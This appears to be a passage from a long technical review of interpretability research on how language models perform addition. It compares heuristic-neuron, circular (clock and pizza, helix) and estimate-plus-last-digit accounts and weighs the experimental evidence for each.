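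If the labels are right, removing the neurons for one rule should mainly reduce accuracy on problems that fit that rule. Nikankin and colleagues tested each rule on 100 problems that fit it and 100 that didn't, all of which the model normally solved, by setting the activations of the rule's neurons to zero. On problems that fit the rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95%. It generally fell less on the others.

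They give two reasons why most answers stayed correct: some neurons don't fire on all the problems that fit their label, and the other rules still favour the correct answer. So they also ran the experiment the other way round, listing all the rules each problem fits and removing the neurons that matched those rules best. Accuracy dropped far more than when they removed the same number of neurons for rules the problem didn't fit. The effect appeared in all four models and was stronger in Llama 3 70B than in Pythia or GPT-J.

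These experiments show that the neurons matter and that their labels predict which problems the model does worse on without them. They are weaker evidence that the model has no algorithm. A network that computed each digit of the answer with an algorithm would also need neurons that promote answers ending in 8, and removing them would also reduce accuracy only on problems whose answers end in 8.

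### Wrong answers and the growth of the rules

Llama 3 8B solved 97% of the additions and 96% of the subtractions in this range. To see why it fails on some problems, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems from all four operations that it got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, so a shortage of rules was not the cause. However, those neurons together added slightly less to the logit of the correct answer. This explains little, because a wrong answer means, by definition, that the correct one had too low a logit. The comparison doesn't identify which rules were too weak or what raised the logit of the wrong answer.

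Pythia's developers published copies of the model from many stages of its training, so researchers can follow how the rules develop. Nikankin and colleagues examined copies taken every 10,000 steps, from step 23,000, the earliest whose arithmetic they considered good, to the last at step 143,000. The heuristic neurons of the finished model appeared gradually. At each stage, the ones that would last to the end accounted for an average of 79% of all the heuristic neurons' contribution to performance. Removing the 25 neurons per layer that best matched a problem brought accuracy close to zero at every stage.

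From this, Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the model is unlikely to have used a separate algorithm at any point in training, and that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training and architecture. Pythia is a poor basis for such a general conclusion. The fully trained model solves only 30% of the additions and 4% of the subtractions, so its training mostly shows a model failing to learn arithmetic. They found the same kind of neurons in Llama 3 70B, which solves 99% of the subtractions, so a bag of heuristics can evidently be very accurate within this range of numbers.

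All four models also encode each of these numbers as a single token, and Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions may not hold for models that use one token per digit.

### Would any neuron earn a label?

Some rule might fit almost any neuron, because the list of candidate rules is long and a neuron needs to match only one. The remainder rules cover division by eleven different numbers, which gives 83 possible remainders for each operand and another 83 for the result. The list also contains many digit patterns and overlapping ranges.

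The threshold of 0.6 is stricter for some rules than for others. A tenth of all sums end in 7, so a neuron with random activations would score about 0.1 on that rule and fail clearly. Half of all sums are even, so the same neuron would score about 0.5 on the rule for even sums, and a modest preference for them would be enough to pass. Nikankin and colleagues chose the threshold by estimating the number of false matches by hand, because nobody knows the true function of each neuron.

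The procedure for direct heuristics can also misclassify a neuron that responds to all sums alike as a detector of particular sums. Suppose a neuron fired equally on every sum, but its output vector raised the logits of the tokens from 240 to 270. Because the procedure multiplies activation by logit, the neuron would score highest on sums in that range.

The overlap score itself is reasonable. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 ways of scoring how well a description fits a neuron by checking whether the score drops when the description becomes much too narrow or much too broad. Only five passed, including the F1 score, which combines the share of the neuron's active cases that fit the description with the share of cases fitting the description that activate the neuron. Nikankin and colleagues always compare two lists of equal length, so the two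 shares are equal and the overlap is an F1 score. It is a lenient version, though, because the number of cases that count as active changes to suit each rule. Oikarinen and colleagues also advise against choosing and scoring a description on the same data, and Nikankin and colleagues used the same grid of problems for both.

A later study, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026), provides some checks on the labels by applying the same procedure and threshold to neurons that matter for arithmetic in symbols, in words and in code. In Llama 3 8B, 594 of 784 such neurons for addition received a label, so important neurons don't get one automatically. All 733 neurons for multiplication received one, so the test reveals little about them. When the problems were in symbols, the addition neurons had more than 2,000 labels in total, mostly for digits, remainders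 and ranges of the result. None had the label for equal operands.

If the labels were arbitrary, they should change when the same problems appear in another format. For addition, 53.9% of the neurons received exactly the same types of label in all three formats, compared with 5.2% when Naganna and colleagues shuffled the labels among neurons. Part of this agreement is automatic, because a neuron's output vector, which helps determine the direct labels, is the same in every format. The removal experiments are still stronger evidence against the objection, because meaningless labels would not predict which problems the model does worse on when neurons are removed.

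### Steering the answer

A stricter test is to make the model produce a chosen wrong answer, not just any error. Du, Zheng and colleagues attempted this with addition in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons* (BlackboxNLP workshop, 2025). They first selected the 320 most influential neurons in the second half of Llama 3 8B, a tenth as many as Nikankin and colleagues had studied. Zeroing these neurons cut accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while zeroing 320 random neurons left it at 92.1%.

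When Du and colleagues applied the matching procedure with the same threshold of 0.6, they could label just 66 of the 320 neurons. They used only rules about a single digit of the result, such as "ends in 6". The earlier figure of 91% also counted ranges, remainders and rules about the operands, so the two results are compatible. Still, the lower figure shows that few of the most important neurons are clean detectors of one digit of the answer.

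They therefore trained linear classifiers to read each digit of the answer from all 320 activations together, which worked more than 90% of the time. The classifiers' weights indicated which neurons mattered most for each digit. To change the model's answer to 120+16 from 136 to 137, for example, they set the top 50 neurons for "ends in 6" to zero and the top 50 for "ends in 7" to their average activation on sums that end in 7.

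This produced the intended last digit in 81.4% of cases and the intended tens digit in 68.1%. It produced the intended hundreds digit in only 39.0%, even with 100 neurons. Changing the last digit also worked less often in subtraction (61.4% with 150 neurons) and in other models (49.4% in Llama 3.2 3B and 42.3% in Llama 3 70B).

Du and colleagues also used steering to fix 213 of 388 sums where the model had got the last digit wrong, by pushing it towards the correct digit. This supports the idea that errors arise when the neurons for the right answer are too weak, although the researchers had to supply the right digit.

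The results are good evidence that a small group of neurons controls the digits of the answer. They are weaker evidence that each neuron follows a simple rule, because the intervention copies the average state of 50 neurons at once, and a group in which no single neuron had a clear meaning could respond in the same way.

Changing a final 0 to a 2 worked in 95.2% of cases, but changing it to a 4 worked in only 29.9%. Many of the worst results were for digits four or five steps apart. This fits badly with the idea that each digit has its own independent set of detector neurons, because then the distance between digits should make no difference. Du and colleagues suspect the cause is the circular arrangement of numbers inside the model.

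There are also signs that the heuristics are organized by digit. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked at heatmaps of the neurons in Llama 3 8B that respond most strongly to the ones, tens or hundreds digits. A neuron for even results belonged to the ones-digit group, and one for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds-digit group. They suggest that heuristic neurons may be parts of larger circuits, each of which produces one digit. They inspected a small set of examples by eye, so the study doesn't establish how many heuristic neurons fit this pattern.

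The rules also leave part of the calculation unexplained. A neuron that fires because 226−68 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 has to get that remainder from the two operands, and its label doesn't explain how. The line code for size could be enough for a rule about the range of the result, because a weighted sum can subtract one size from another, but a rule about remainders needs a code that repeats. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and a close relative of Llama 3 8B, and proposed that these models combine the operands by rotating them on circles.

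## The view that models add by rotating numbers on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that language models add in much the same way as a clock, but on several circles at once. On a clock, three hours after ten is one. Each hour is 30°, so ten is at 300° and three more hours add 90°. The total, 390°, is the same position as 30°, which is one o'clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark took the idea from research on tiny networks trained only to add, where researchers can check nearly every weight.

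### Adding two angles

On the circle of period 10, neighbouring numbers are 36° apart, so 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°. Adding these angles gives 540°, or one and a half turns, which ends at 180°, the position of 5. The sum 6+9 therefore ends in 5. The carried ten corresponds to the full turn, which doesn't change the position on this circle.

A network doesn't store the angle itself, only the cosine and sine that give the point's position, and adding the coordinates of two points doesn't add their angles. For that it needs two identities from trigonometry:

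cos(x+y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x+y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The point for 6 is (−0.81, −0.59) and the point for 9 is (0.81, −0.59). The first identity gives (−0.81)(0.81) − (−0.59)(−0.59), which is −1, and the second gives 0. The point (−1, 0) lies at 180°, so the answer is again 5.

Every term in these identities multiplies a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. This multiplication is the hard part for a transformer, because most of its operations are weighted sums, and no weighted sum of the coordinates equals their product. The transformer has to multiply using either attention, where a weight that depends on one token scales a vector from another, or the nonlinear function in its neurons.

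### A network that adds modulo 113

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add numbers from 0 to 112, starting again from 0 whenever the total reached 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these but still failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it solved nearly all the unseen pairs, so by then it had a general method.

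The finished network had placed the numbers on circles, five of which mattered. On the circle with frequency k, the number n lies at the angle wₖn, where wₖ = 2πk/113. For k = 14, for example, each step from one number to the next moves the point 14/113 of a turn. The network combines the two operands into the angle wₖ(a+b) and gives each candidate answer c a score of

cos(wₖ(a + b − c)).

Each circle gives the correct answer a score of 1, but it also gives some wrong answers nearly the same score. For example, an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998 on the circle for k = 14 but −0.99 on the circle for k = 35. The network adds the scores from all five circles, and only the correct answer scores high on every one.

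A weighted sum of these five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's logits. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the logits, the network's loss, a measure of its error, rose considerably. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. The network developed this method gradually while it was still failing on new pairs, and its accuracy on them jumped only once training had started to remove the memorised answers.

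This evidence is unusually complete, but it doesn't fully explain the multiplication step. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that Nanda and colleagues described the neurons' inputs and outputs, but not how the neurons compute the outputs from the inputs.

### The Pizza

A network can also add on circles without multiplying. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the name "Clock" to the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, then described a different one. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. In one version, they fixed the attention weights so that attention could only add the two operands' vectors. This network also placed numbers on circles and got every sum right.

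The Pizza algorithm starts by averaging the two points. On the circle of period 10, the midpoint between 6 and 9 is (0, −0.59), which lies in the direction of 270°. Doubling that angle gives 540°, the sum of the angles for 6 and 9, which is the same direction as 180°, the position of 5. The midpoints for all pairs whose sum ends in 5 lie on one line through the centre, at either 90° or 270°. Each possible answer has two opposite slices of the disc, which is why Zhong and colleagues gave the algorithm its name. Doubling an angle requires little more than absolute values, which ordinary neurons can compute easily, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

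The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The pairs 2+7, 3+8 and 4+9 all have their midpoint exactly at the centre, although their sums end in 9, 1 and 3. More generally, the score for each candidate becomes

|cos(wₖ(a − b)/2)| · cos(wₖ(a + b − c)),

so the signal weakens as the operands get closer to opposite positions. Zhong and colleagues used this extra factor to identify the algorithm. When they left the network only one circle, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula for 75%. One circle was enough for 32.8% of the sums and three circles for 91.4%, because numbers that are opposite each other on one circle usually aren't on another.

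Yip and colleagues later worked out how the neurons double the angle. Each neuron responds most strongly to one direction φ and pushes the output in a direction with twice that angle. If s is half the combined angle of the operands and t is the angle of a candidate answer, the total over many neurons with evenly spread directions approximates the integral

∫ max(0, cos(s + φ)) · cos(t + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − t),

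taken over a full turn. The right-hand side is largest when t equals 2s, which is the position of the correct answer. No single neuron does the doubling. Each contributes one thin strip of the area under a curve.

The algorithm a network learned seemed to depend on its attention. When Zhong and colleagues varied how freely attention could operate, networks with strong attention mostly looked like Clocks and those with weak attention mostly looked like Pizzas. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had circular embeddings, and with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. Large language models have dozens of layers, so we can't assume from these tiny networks that a language model will use circles.

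Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the distinction between Clock and Pizza. They examined the two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the inputs to the neurons of one frequency formed a filled disc, as the Pizza predicts, and two directions captured more than 99% of their variance. They also compared hundreds of newly trained networks and found almost no difference between the two designs. They conclude that the pure Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these solutions approximate the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result in number theory that identifies a number from its remainders when divided by several suitable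 divisors.

"Adding by rotation" can mean two things. The weaker claim is that a network takes the circle positions of a and b and produces the circle position of a+b. The stronger claim is that it also computes that position by multiplying coordinates, following the trigonometric identities for adding angles. The evidence from language models mostly concerns the weaker claim.

### The generalized helix

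Kantamneni and Tegmark gave three language models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J solved 80.5% of them, Pythia 6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. They proposed that these models store a number a as

helix(a) = C · B(a),

where B(a) is a list of nine values:

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)].

The first value is the number's size and the other eight are its coordinates on circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C, which the researchers fit separately for each layer, maps these values into the model's much longer vector. With a single circle, the points would form a helix, or corkscrew. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the shape a generalized helix because it has four circles sharing one line.

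Kantamneni and Tegmark chose periods 2, 5 and 10 for the helix because a Fourier transform of GPT-J's vectors had spikes there. Period 100 also had a large component, but they chose it partly because people write numbers in base 10. The spike at period 2 appears when the analysis covers the numbers 0 to 359 but disappears when 360 is added, so the evidence for the helix has to come from patching experiments rather than the Fourier transform.

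For example, a researcher runs GPT-J on 21+59 and replaces the vector at "21" with the helix fitted to 36. If the helix contains the information the model uses, the logit of 95 should rise. Kantamneni and Tegmark compared this rise with the effect of inserting the model's actual vector for 36 and with three simpler fits: one using only the circles, one using the first nine principal components (the directions in which the vectors vary most), and one using nine powers of a. The table gives the average rise in the correct answer's logit at the best layer, for addition and five other tasks.

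| Task | Actual vector | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

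For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the actual vector. Leaving out the line lowered this only to 82%, so most of the effect came from the circles. The nine principal components did worse than the helix, even though no other nine directions capture more of the variation in the vectors. The directions that matter for addition are evidently not just those along which the vectors vary most.

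The result also passed two checks for overfitting. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers worked on the other 20%, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. When Kantamneni and Tegmark removed the helix directions from GPT-J's vectors, they did about as much damage as when they removed the vectors entirely, so GPT-J clearly relies on the helix when it adds. However, the scores measure how much the correct answer's logit rises, not how often the patched model answers correctly.

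The principal components did better than the helix in three of the other tasks. The equation x − a = 0 is the most informative of these because the answer is a itself, so no calculation is required. GPT-J's number vectors must therefore contain something useful that the helix leaves out, as Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge.

### From two helices to one

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the calculation most closely in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, and simpler MLP layers than Llama's. They divide it into four steps. First, the model represents a and b as helices at their own positions. Then a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them there into the helix for a+b, and MLP layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into logits for the answer.

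For 36+59, the third step would have to produce these angles:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Total | What it says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | It is divisible by 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

This method has no separate step for carrying a one. The angle on the circle of period 100 increases by the same amount from 89 to 90 as from 88 to 89, so it already includes the effect of the carry. For totals of 100 or more, the model also needs the line or some other way to represent size.

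Patching attention heads provided the evidence for the copying step. Restoring 20 of the 448 heads achieved 84% of the effect of restoring all 448. Kantamneni and Tegmark classified 11 of the 20 as carrying the helices for a and b. Another five, mostly in layers 24 to 26, pass the finished helix for a+b to the output, and the remaining four, in layers 15 to 18, do some of both. Those four may help build the sum, but patching showed that the MLP layers matter far more.

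To distinguish the layers that build the helix for a+b from those that read it, the researchers measured how much of each layer's effect reaches the logits directly and how much passes through later components. The outputs of MLP layers 14 to 18 increasingly resemble the helix for a+b, and later components use most of what these layers produce. From layer 19 on, the resemblance weakens and more of the effect goes directly to the logits. At some layers, the nine-part helix for a+b reproduced the vector at the last position better than 27 principal components did. Such a close fit from so few parts would be hard to explain if the model did not represent the total in roughly this form.

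### What the neurons respond to

If the account is right, individual neurons should respond periodically to the operands and their sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark selected the 4,587 most influential neurons in GPT-J, about 1% of the total. When they fixed all the other neurons at their average values, the model still solved 80% of the test problems.

For each of these neurons, they modelled the weighted sum that it computes before applying its nonlinear function:

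N(a,b) = Σₜ [ cₜ · t + Σ_T c_{T,t} · cos(2π(t − d_{T,t})/T) ].

Here t stands in turn for a, b and a+b, T runs over the four periods, and c and d are constants fitted separately for each neuron. When the researchers replaced the neurons' real values with these formulas, the model kept about 75% of its performance. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 depended mainly on the terms for a and b, and later neurons mainly on the terms for a+b, which fits the division between building and reading.

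The 75% figure is less independent of the earlier results than it looks, because if the residual stream contains helices for a, b and a+b, any weighted sum that reads them must follow a formula of this kind. The fits confirm that important neurons read from the helices, but they describe only each neuron's input and not what the neuron does with it, which is where any multiplication would have to happen. The formula also has 27 adjustable constants per neuron, so it can fit a wide variety of patterns.

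### The missing step and the weaker fit in Llama

Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that they could not isolate the calculation that turns the helices for a and b into the helix for a+b. They suppose that the model uses the trigonometric identities, but a Pizza-like procedure could start from the same circles and reach the same answer. The evidence therefore supports the claim that GPT-J adds on circles, but its use of the Clock algorithm remains a hypothesis.

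The account is also weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, the model that adds best. Patching in the helix for a single operand worked well, but patching in the helix for a+b had much less effect at the last position than it did in GPT-J or Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama's gated MLP layers allow other algorithms. In a gated layer, each neuron multiplies two weighted sums instead of transforming one. But the Clock requires multiplication, so gating could equally make rotation easier, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) later found 28 neurons in one layer of this model that compute sums on circles.

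In a post about their paper, Kantamneni and Tegmark say that models probably use several coupled algorithms. They also limit the account to numbers that fit into one token. Gemma 2 9B, a Google model that reads each digit as a separate token, would need another process to combine the digits. Even in GPT-J, values along the main direction for size jump at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. An experiment with operands up to 99 can't show whether the model would use the same circles to add 336 and 259.

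### Why circles instead of a line

Rotation seems a more complicated way to add than necessary. If a model stored numbers at evenly spaced points along a line, attention could copy both operands into the same direction at the last position. The residual stream would then add them automatically, without any multiplication.

Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that such a line would be too imprecise. To test this, they fitted a line to GPT-J's vectors for the numbers from 0 to 99, added the two operands' positions on it, and counted the sum as correct if the result was closer to the true total's position than to any other number's. The line fitted closely, with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit. But for totals below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. With a hundred numbers on the line, neighbours are so close together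 that small deviations in the operands' positions are enough to produce the wrong total.

Circles with short periods leave more room for error. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a 2026 article from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the example of 17, which the circle of period 100 barely separates from 16 and 18. The circle of period 2 rules out both neighbours because they are even. A model can therefore tolerate an imprecise position on the circle of period 100 as long as its positions on the short-period circles are accurate. Kantamneni and Tegmark compare this to people's preference for decimal digits over slide rules, which add lengths and can be read only as precisely as the eye allows.

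The test shows that GPT-J's line is too noisy for exact addition, but it doesn't rule out that training could produce a better one. The researchers describe the result as preliminary.

GPT-J's mistakes fit the noise explanation, however. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were ten too low and 27.9% were ten too high, so the last digit was usually right. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the model's logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so answers that differ from the correct one by ten also score highly. The logits also tend to be higher for smaller numbers, which would explain why answers ten too low are more common.

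A forgotten carry would also make an answer ten too low. But answers that were ten too low were not significantly more likely than the model's other mistakes to involve last digits that add up to more than ten. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore attribute these errors to the final step, in which the model converts the helix for the total into a number. They treat the lack of a significant difference as ruling out forgotten carries altogether, but the evidence is weaker than that.

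## The view that models combine an estimate with an exact last digit

When GPT-J gets a sum wrong, its answer typically ends in the right digit but is ten too low or ten too high. A model would make this mistake if it estimated the total and worked out the last digit separately. Two research groups have found evidence of this separation, one in GPT-2 XL and the other in Claude 3.5 Haiku. On this view, a model answers 36+59 with 95 because 95 is the only number near its estimate that ends in 5.

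### Slow and fast waves in GPT-2 XL

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, meaning they trained the finished model further, on sums of two numbers up to 260. This limit ensured that every total fitted into one token. They phrased the questions in five ways, such as "Put together 15 and 93." The model correctly answered 99.74% of the sums that were not in its training data.

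The model reached its answers in stages. Between layers 20 and 30 of 48, the logit lens seldom showed the correct total but often showed a number within 10 of it. To find the source of the precision, Zhou and colleagues applied the output step to each attention and MLP layer separately. For 15+93, some layers mostly raised the logits of numbers around 108. Others raised the logits of all numbers that have the same remainder as 108 after division by a number such as 2, 5 or 10. The MLP in layer 33 raised the logits of even numbers, and attention in layer 40 raised those of numbers with the same remainder as 108 after division by 5 or 10.

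They then applied a Fourier transform to these logits, treating them as a curve over the possible answers from 0 to 520. The transform splits the curve into waves with periods of 520, 260, 173.3 and so on. Zhou and colleagues called a wave slow (low-frequency) if its period was longer than 10.4 and fast (high-frequency) otherwise. The MLP layers produced strong waves of both kinds. The attention layers produced strong fast waves, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, but no strong slow ones.

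As with the circles, slow waves give neighbouring numbers almost the same score, while fast waves repeat so often that they give many distant numbers the same score. A wave with period 520 that peaks at 108 gives 109 a score of 0.99993 of the maximum (cos(2π/520)). When Zhou and colleagues kept only the wave with period 520 in the outputs of all layers, the model's answers formed a bell curve around the correct total, and more than 96% of them were wrong. When they kept only the wave with period 2, the answer was correctly odd or even 99.59% of the time. For 15+93, the five strongest waves in the final logits were enough to produce a peak at 108.

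### Filtering out one kind of wave

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the model needs both slow and fast waves by filtering the layers' outputs. They replaced each output vector with the closest vector that adds no slow waves, or no fast waves, to the logits. The table gives the model's accuracy after filtering.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
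| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors also differed. Without slow waves from the MLP layers, the model's answers had the correct last digit but were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100. Without fast waves from attention, the model kept a good estimate but lost the exact last digit, and its errors were all smaller than 6.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLP layers mainly estimate the size of the total and attention mainly determines its remainders. The first claim is well supported, but the division is less clean for the last digit. Removing the fast waves from attention lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points and removing them from the MLP layers lowered it by 2, but removing them from both lowered it by 73. If only attention supplied the last digit, removing the MLP layers' fast waves as well should have made little further difference. The MLP layers evidently supply some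 of the same information, which keeps many answers correct when attention's fast waves are removed.

The filters also act on what attention adds to the logits, which attention may not have computed itself. The prompts have more tokens after the second number, including the word "Answer", and MLP layers at those positions could compute a remainder that attention then copies to the end of the prompt. The experiment can't distinguish this from addition within the attention layers.

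Fu and colleagues, who included all four researchers from this study, cited it in 2026 as a case where researchers had inferred too much from spikes in a Fourier spectrum. They showed that a spike doesn't guarantee that a network can easily read the remainder. This criticism applies less to the filtering results, because removing the waves changed the answers as the account predicts.

### What the model learns from ordinary text

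The fast waves appear to depend on pre-training, the general training on text before fine-tuning. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on the same sums starting from random weights, its accuracy levelled off at 94.44%. Its embeddings and logits had no spikes at short periods, and its answers were always within 2 of the correct total. The model had apparently learned to estimate very well but had no separate method for the last digit.

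A smaller version of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, reached only 53.95% accuracy when trained from random weights. Zhou and colleagues then gave it the pre-trained model's number embeddings, kept these fixed, and trained everything else from scratch. Accuracy rose to 100% in all five runs. The embeddings therefore supply what the model was missing, probably the periodic code, although the rise in accuracy doesn't show that the new network uses this code in the same way as the original.

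Models can also acquire such a code without pre-training on text, as Fu and colleagues' models did from nine-digit sums alone. When every number fitted into one token, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the outcome depended on chance and on the training procedure. With the AdamW optimizer, one run eventually learned to solve new sums and another never did. With Muon, spikes appeared at periods unrelated to the decimal system. GPT-2 XL's failure to find the periodic code when trained from scratch may therefore be specific to the task and the training set-up.

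Zhou and colleagues also tested models they had not fine-tuned. GPT-J and Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, showed the same spikes in their logits when the prompt included four solved examples. 93% of GPT-J's errors and 73% of Phi-2's were multiples of 10. The share was 87% for Google's PaLM 2 and 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose internal values weren't available. These errors fit the account but are weak evidence for it, because a model that gets a single digit other than the last one wrong for any other reason, such as a faulty rule for the tens digit, also produces an error that is a multiple of 10.

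### From 36+59 to 95 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The second study describes the two parts of the calculation in more detail. Ameisen and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku processes the prompt "calc: 36+59=", and Lindsey and colleagues extended the analysis. To find out what each feature responds to, they plotted its activation at the "=" token as a heatmap over all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, as Nikankin and colleagues had done for neurons. A feature that responds to one pair of last digits produces a regular pattern of dots.

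The graph contains these two chains of features:

| Step | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Reading an operand | add something near 57 | add a number that ends in 9 |
| Combining the operands | something near 36 plus something near 60 | ends in 6 plus ends in 9 |
| Property of the total | near 92 | ends in 5 |

Both chains feed features for totals that end in 95, and the model's answer is 95. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), describes these two chains, but the full graph also has a third chain of intermediate precision. The graph has no step that carries a 1, although Claude's explanation includes one when a user asks how it got the answer.

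The features in the middle row are lookup-table features. The last-digit feature is active when one operand ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes totals that end in 5. It works like an entry in the addition table that children memorise.

### Why the model needs no separate carry

Suppose the estimate is e, the true total is s, and the two differ by at most 4. Every other number with the same last digit as s is at least 10 away from s, so it is at least 6 away from e. That makes s the closest number to the estimate with the correct last digit. If d is that digit, the answer is

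d + 10 × round((e − d)/10).

For 36+59, the last digit d is 5 and the estimate e is 92. Subtracting 5 from 92 and dividing by 10 gives 8.7, which rounds to 9, so the answer is 95. The nearest alternatives that end in 5 are 85, which is 7 away from the estimate, and 105, which is 13 away.

If the estimate were 89 instead, the division would give 8.4, which rounds to 8, and the answer would be 85. This has the correct last digit but is ten too low. An estimate of 101 would give 105, which is ten too high. A moderately bad estimate therefore causes an error of exactly ten, not three or four.

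Features for "near 92" can raise the logits of all numbers in that region, while features for "ends in 5" raise those of 75, 85, 95 and 105. Together they raise the logit of 95 the most, so the network doesn't need a separate step for this rounding. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophy paper, makes a similar point about the addition circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, whose parallel computations are each ambiguous but together determine the answer.

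This method still has to account for the carry. Two numbers with the same tens digits as 36 and 59 can have any total from 80 to 98, which includes both 85 and 95. Choosing between them amounts to deciding whether the ones column carries, so the estimate has to reflect, at least coarsely, the size of the ones digits as well as the tens digits. If each operand's estimate is within 2 of its true value, the estimate of the total is within 4 and already includes the effect of the carry.

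The measured estimates are about as precise as this view requires. GPT-2 XL's errors stayed below 6 without the fast waves from attention. When Ameisen and colleagues set Claude's "6 plus 9" feature to a negative value, the answers spread over a range of about five numbers.

### Why there is a lookup table

A feature that responds directly to every sum ending in 5 might seem simpler than a separate one for each pair of digits. Ameisen and colleagues show why a network can't generally build such a feature in one step. Before its nonlinear function, an ordinary neuron or feature just adds up its inputs, so each operand makes its own contribution. If f(a, b) is the result for operands a and b, then

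f(6, 9) + f(7, 8) = f(6, 8) + f(7, 9),

because both sides contain the same four contributions. A feature for totals ending in 5 should be active for 6+9 and 7+8, so both terms on the left must be high. Then at least one term on the right must be high too, and the feature would also respond to 6+8 or 7+9, whose totals end in 4 and 6.

The network can avoid this by first detecting particular pairs and then grouping them. In the substitute model, features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from the features for both "6 plus 9" and "7 plus 8", which fits this pattern.

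The argument doesn't apply to gated MLP layers such as Llama's, whose neurons can multiply. If s is the sum of two small numbers, a neuron that multiplies s − 4 by 6 − s gives 1 when s is 5 and 0 when s is 4 or 6. It can therefore respond to 1+4 and 2+3 but not to 1+3 or 2+4, without a lookup step.

The lookup table may also partly reflect the research method. The substitute model consists of features that are each on or off for a particular pattern, so it tends to break a smooth computation into many separate cases. A 2025 update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread acknowledges that the lookup-table description is "accurate in some sense" but misses key structure in the model. It cites research in which numbers are arranged geometrically so that arithmetic becomes a simple transformation. It adds that capturing all of a model's computation with on-or-off features would probably require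 an astronomical number of them.

### The same feature in tables and citations

Lindsey and colleagues found the "6 plus 9" feature active in many passages of ordinary text that were not arithmetic problems. In a table of astronomical measurements, one measurement period had started at minute 6 and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model could predict that this one would end at minute 45. In a column of costs, each entry was meant to be $8,970 higher than the last, so the entry after $26,880 should begin with 35, which in thousands is roughly 26 plus 9.

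The feature was also active in academic citations. In one, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959+36, or 1995. The attribution graph for this citation contained five of the features from the plain sum, along with some features for journals founded around 1960 and others for journals founded in a year ending in 0. The graph therefore also represents the founding year as an approximate value and a last digit.

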